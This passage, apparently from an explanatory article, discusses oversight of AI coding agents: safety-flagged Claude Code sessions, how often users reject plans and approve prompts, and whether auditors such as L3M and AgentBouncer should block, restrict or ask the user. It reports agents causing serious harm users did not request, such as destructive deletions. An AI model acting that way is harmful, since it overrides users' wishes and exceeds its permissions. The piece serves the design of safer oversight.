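Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

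Users seem to pay more attention to some decisions than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. They may dislike a plan's approach rather than see a danger in it, but they must at least be reading the plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line summaries of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without looking closely. The researchers suggest that such a summary gives people something concrete to check, although careful people may also be more likely to read one.

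L3M applies this idea by showing the person the effect of an action and the reviewer's objection instead of a raw command. For the deletion tool, that could be a list of the files it would remove. Eisenach and colleagues also recommend changing or removing any type of request that people almost always approve. Neither they nor Anthropic measured how many dangerous actions people catch under these conditions. If automation handles all the easy cases, people see only the hardest ones and may get little practice at judging them.

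### What to do with an uncertain verdict

When the auditor can't decide, the system can block the tool, admit it with fewer permissions or ask someone.

Blocking does little to disrupt the agent's work if it is rare and the agent has another way to do the job. In L3M's tests, the agent solved 43.2% of tasks when the system rejected every action on which the agent and reviewer still disagreed, and 40.5% when it approved them all. The difference was not significant, probably because such disagreements were rare. Blocking a single step is also less disruptive than blocking a whole tool. AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one request in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result. Blocking is much more disruptive when the auditor is often uncertain, since the agent then loses many useful tools or spends its time looking for alternatives. Auto mode limits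 this by handing control to the user after repeated blocks.

Restricting a tool's permissions lets the agent use it while limiting the damage if the auditor missed something. The deletion tool might be allowed to access only one folder, or only to list files. But some tools can't do their job under such limits, as the drop from 41.7% to 27.0% in L3M's tests suggests. Someone also has to choose the limits, and the tool can still do harm within them. Saved copies of deleted files reduce that harm, but only for as long as the system keeps them.

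Asking is the only way to learn what the user wants if the request doesn't make it clear. Asking takes the user's time, and work may stop until someone answers. Each unnecessary question probably also makes people less likely to read the next one. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to check with them when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted this before changes to critical or security-sensitive code.

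The best choice depends on what remains uncertain after the audit. If it is unclear whether "free up space" includes old photographs, only the user can answer. If the audit can't confirm that the deletion tool stays inside the exports folder, the system can restrict the tool to that folder without asking anyone. If the files have no backup and nobody is available to answer, the system should block the deletion, because the user can delete the files later but could not recover them once deleted.
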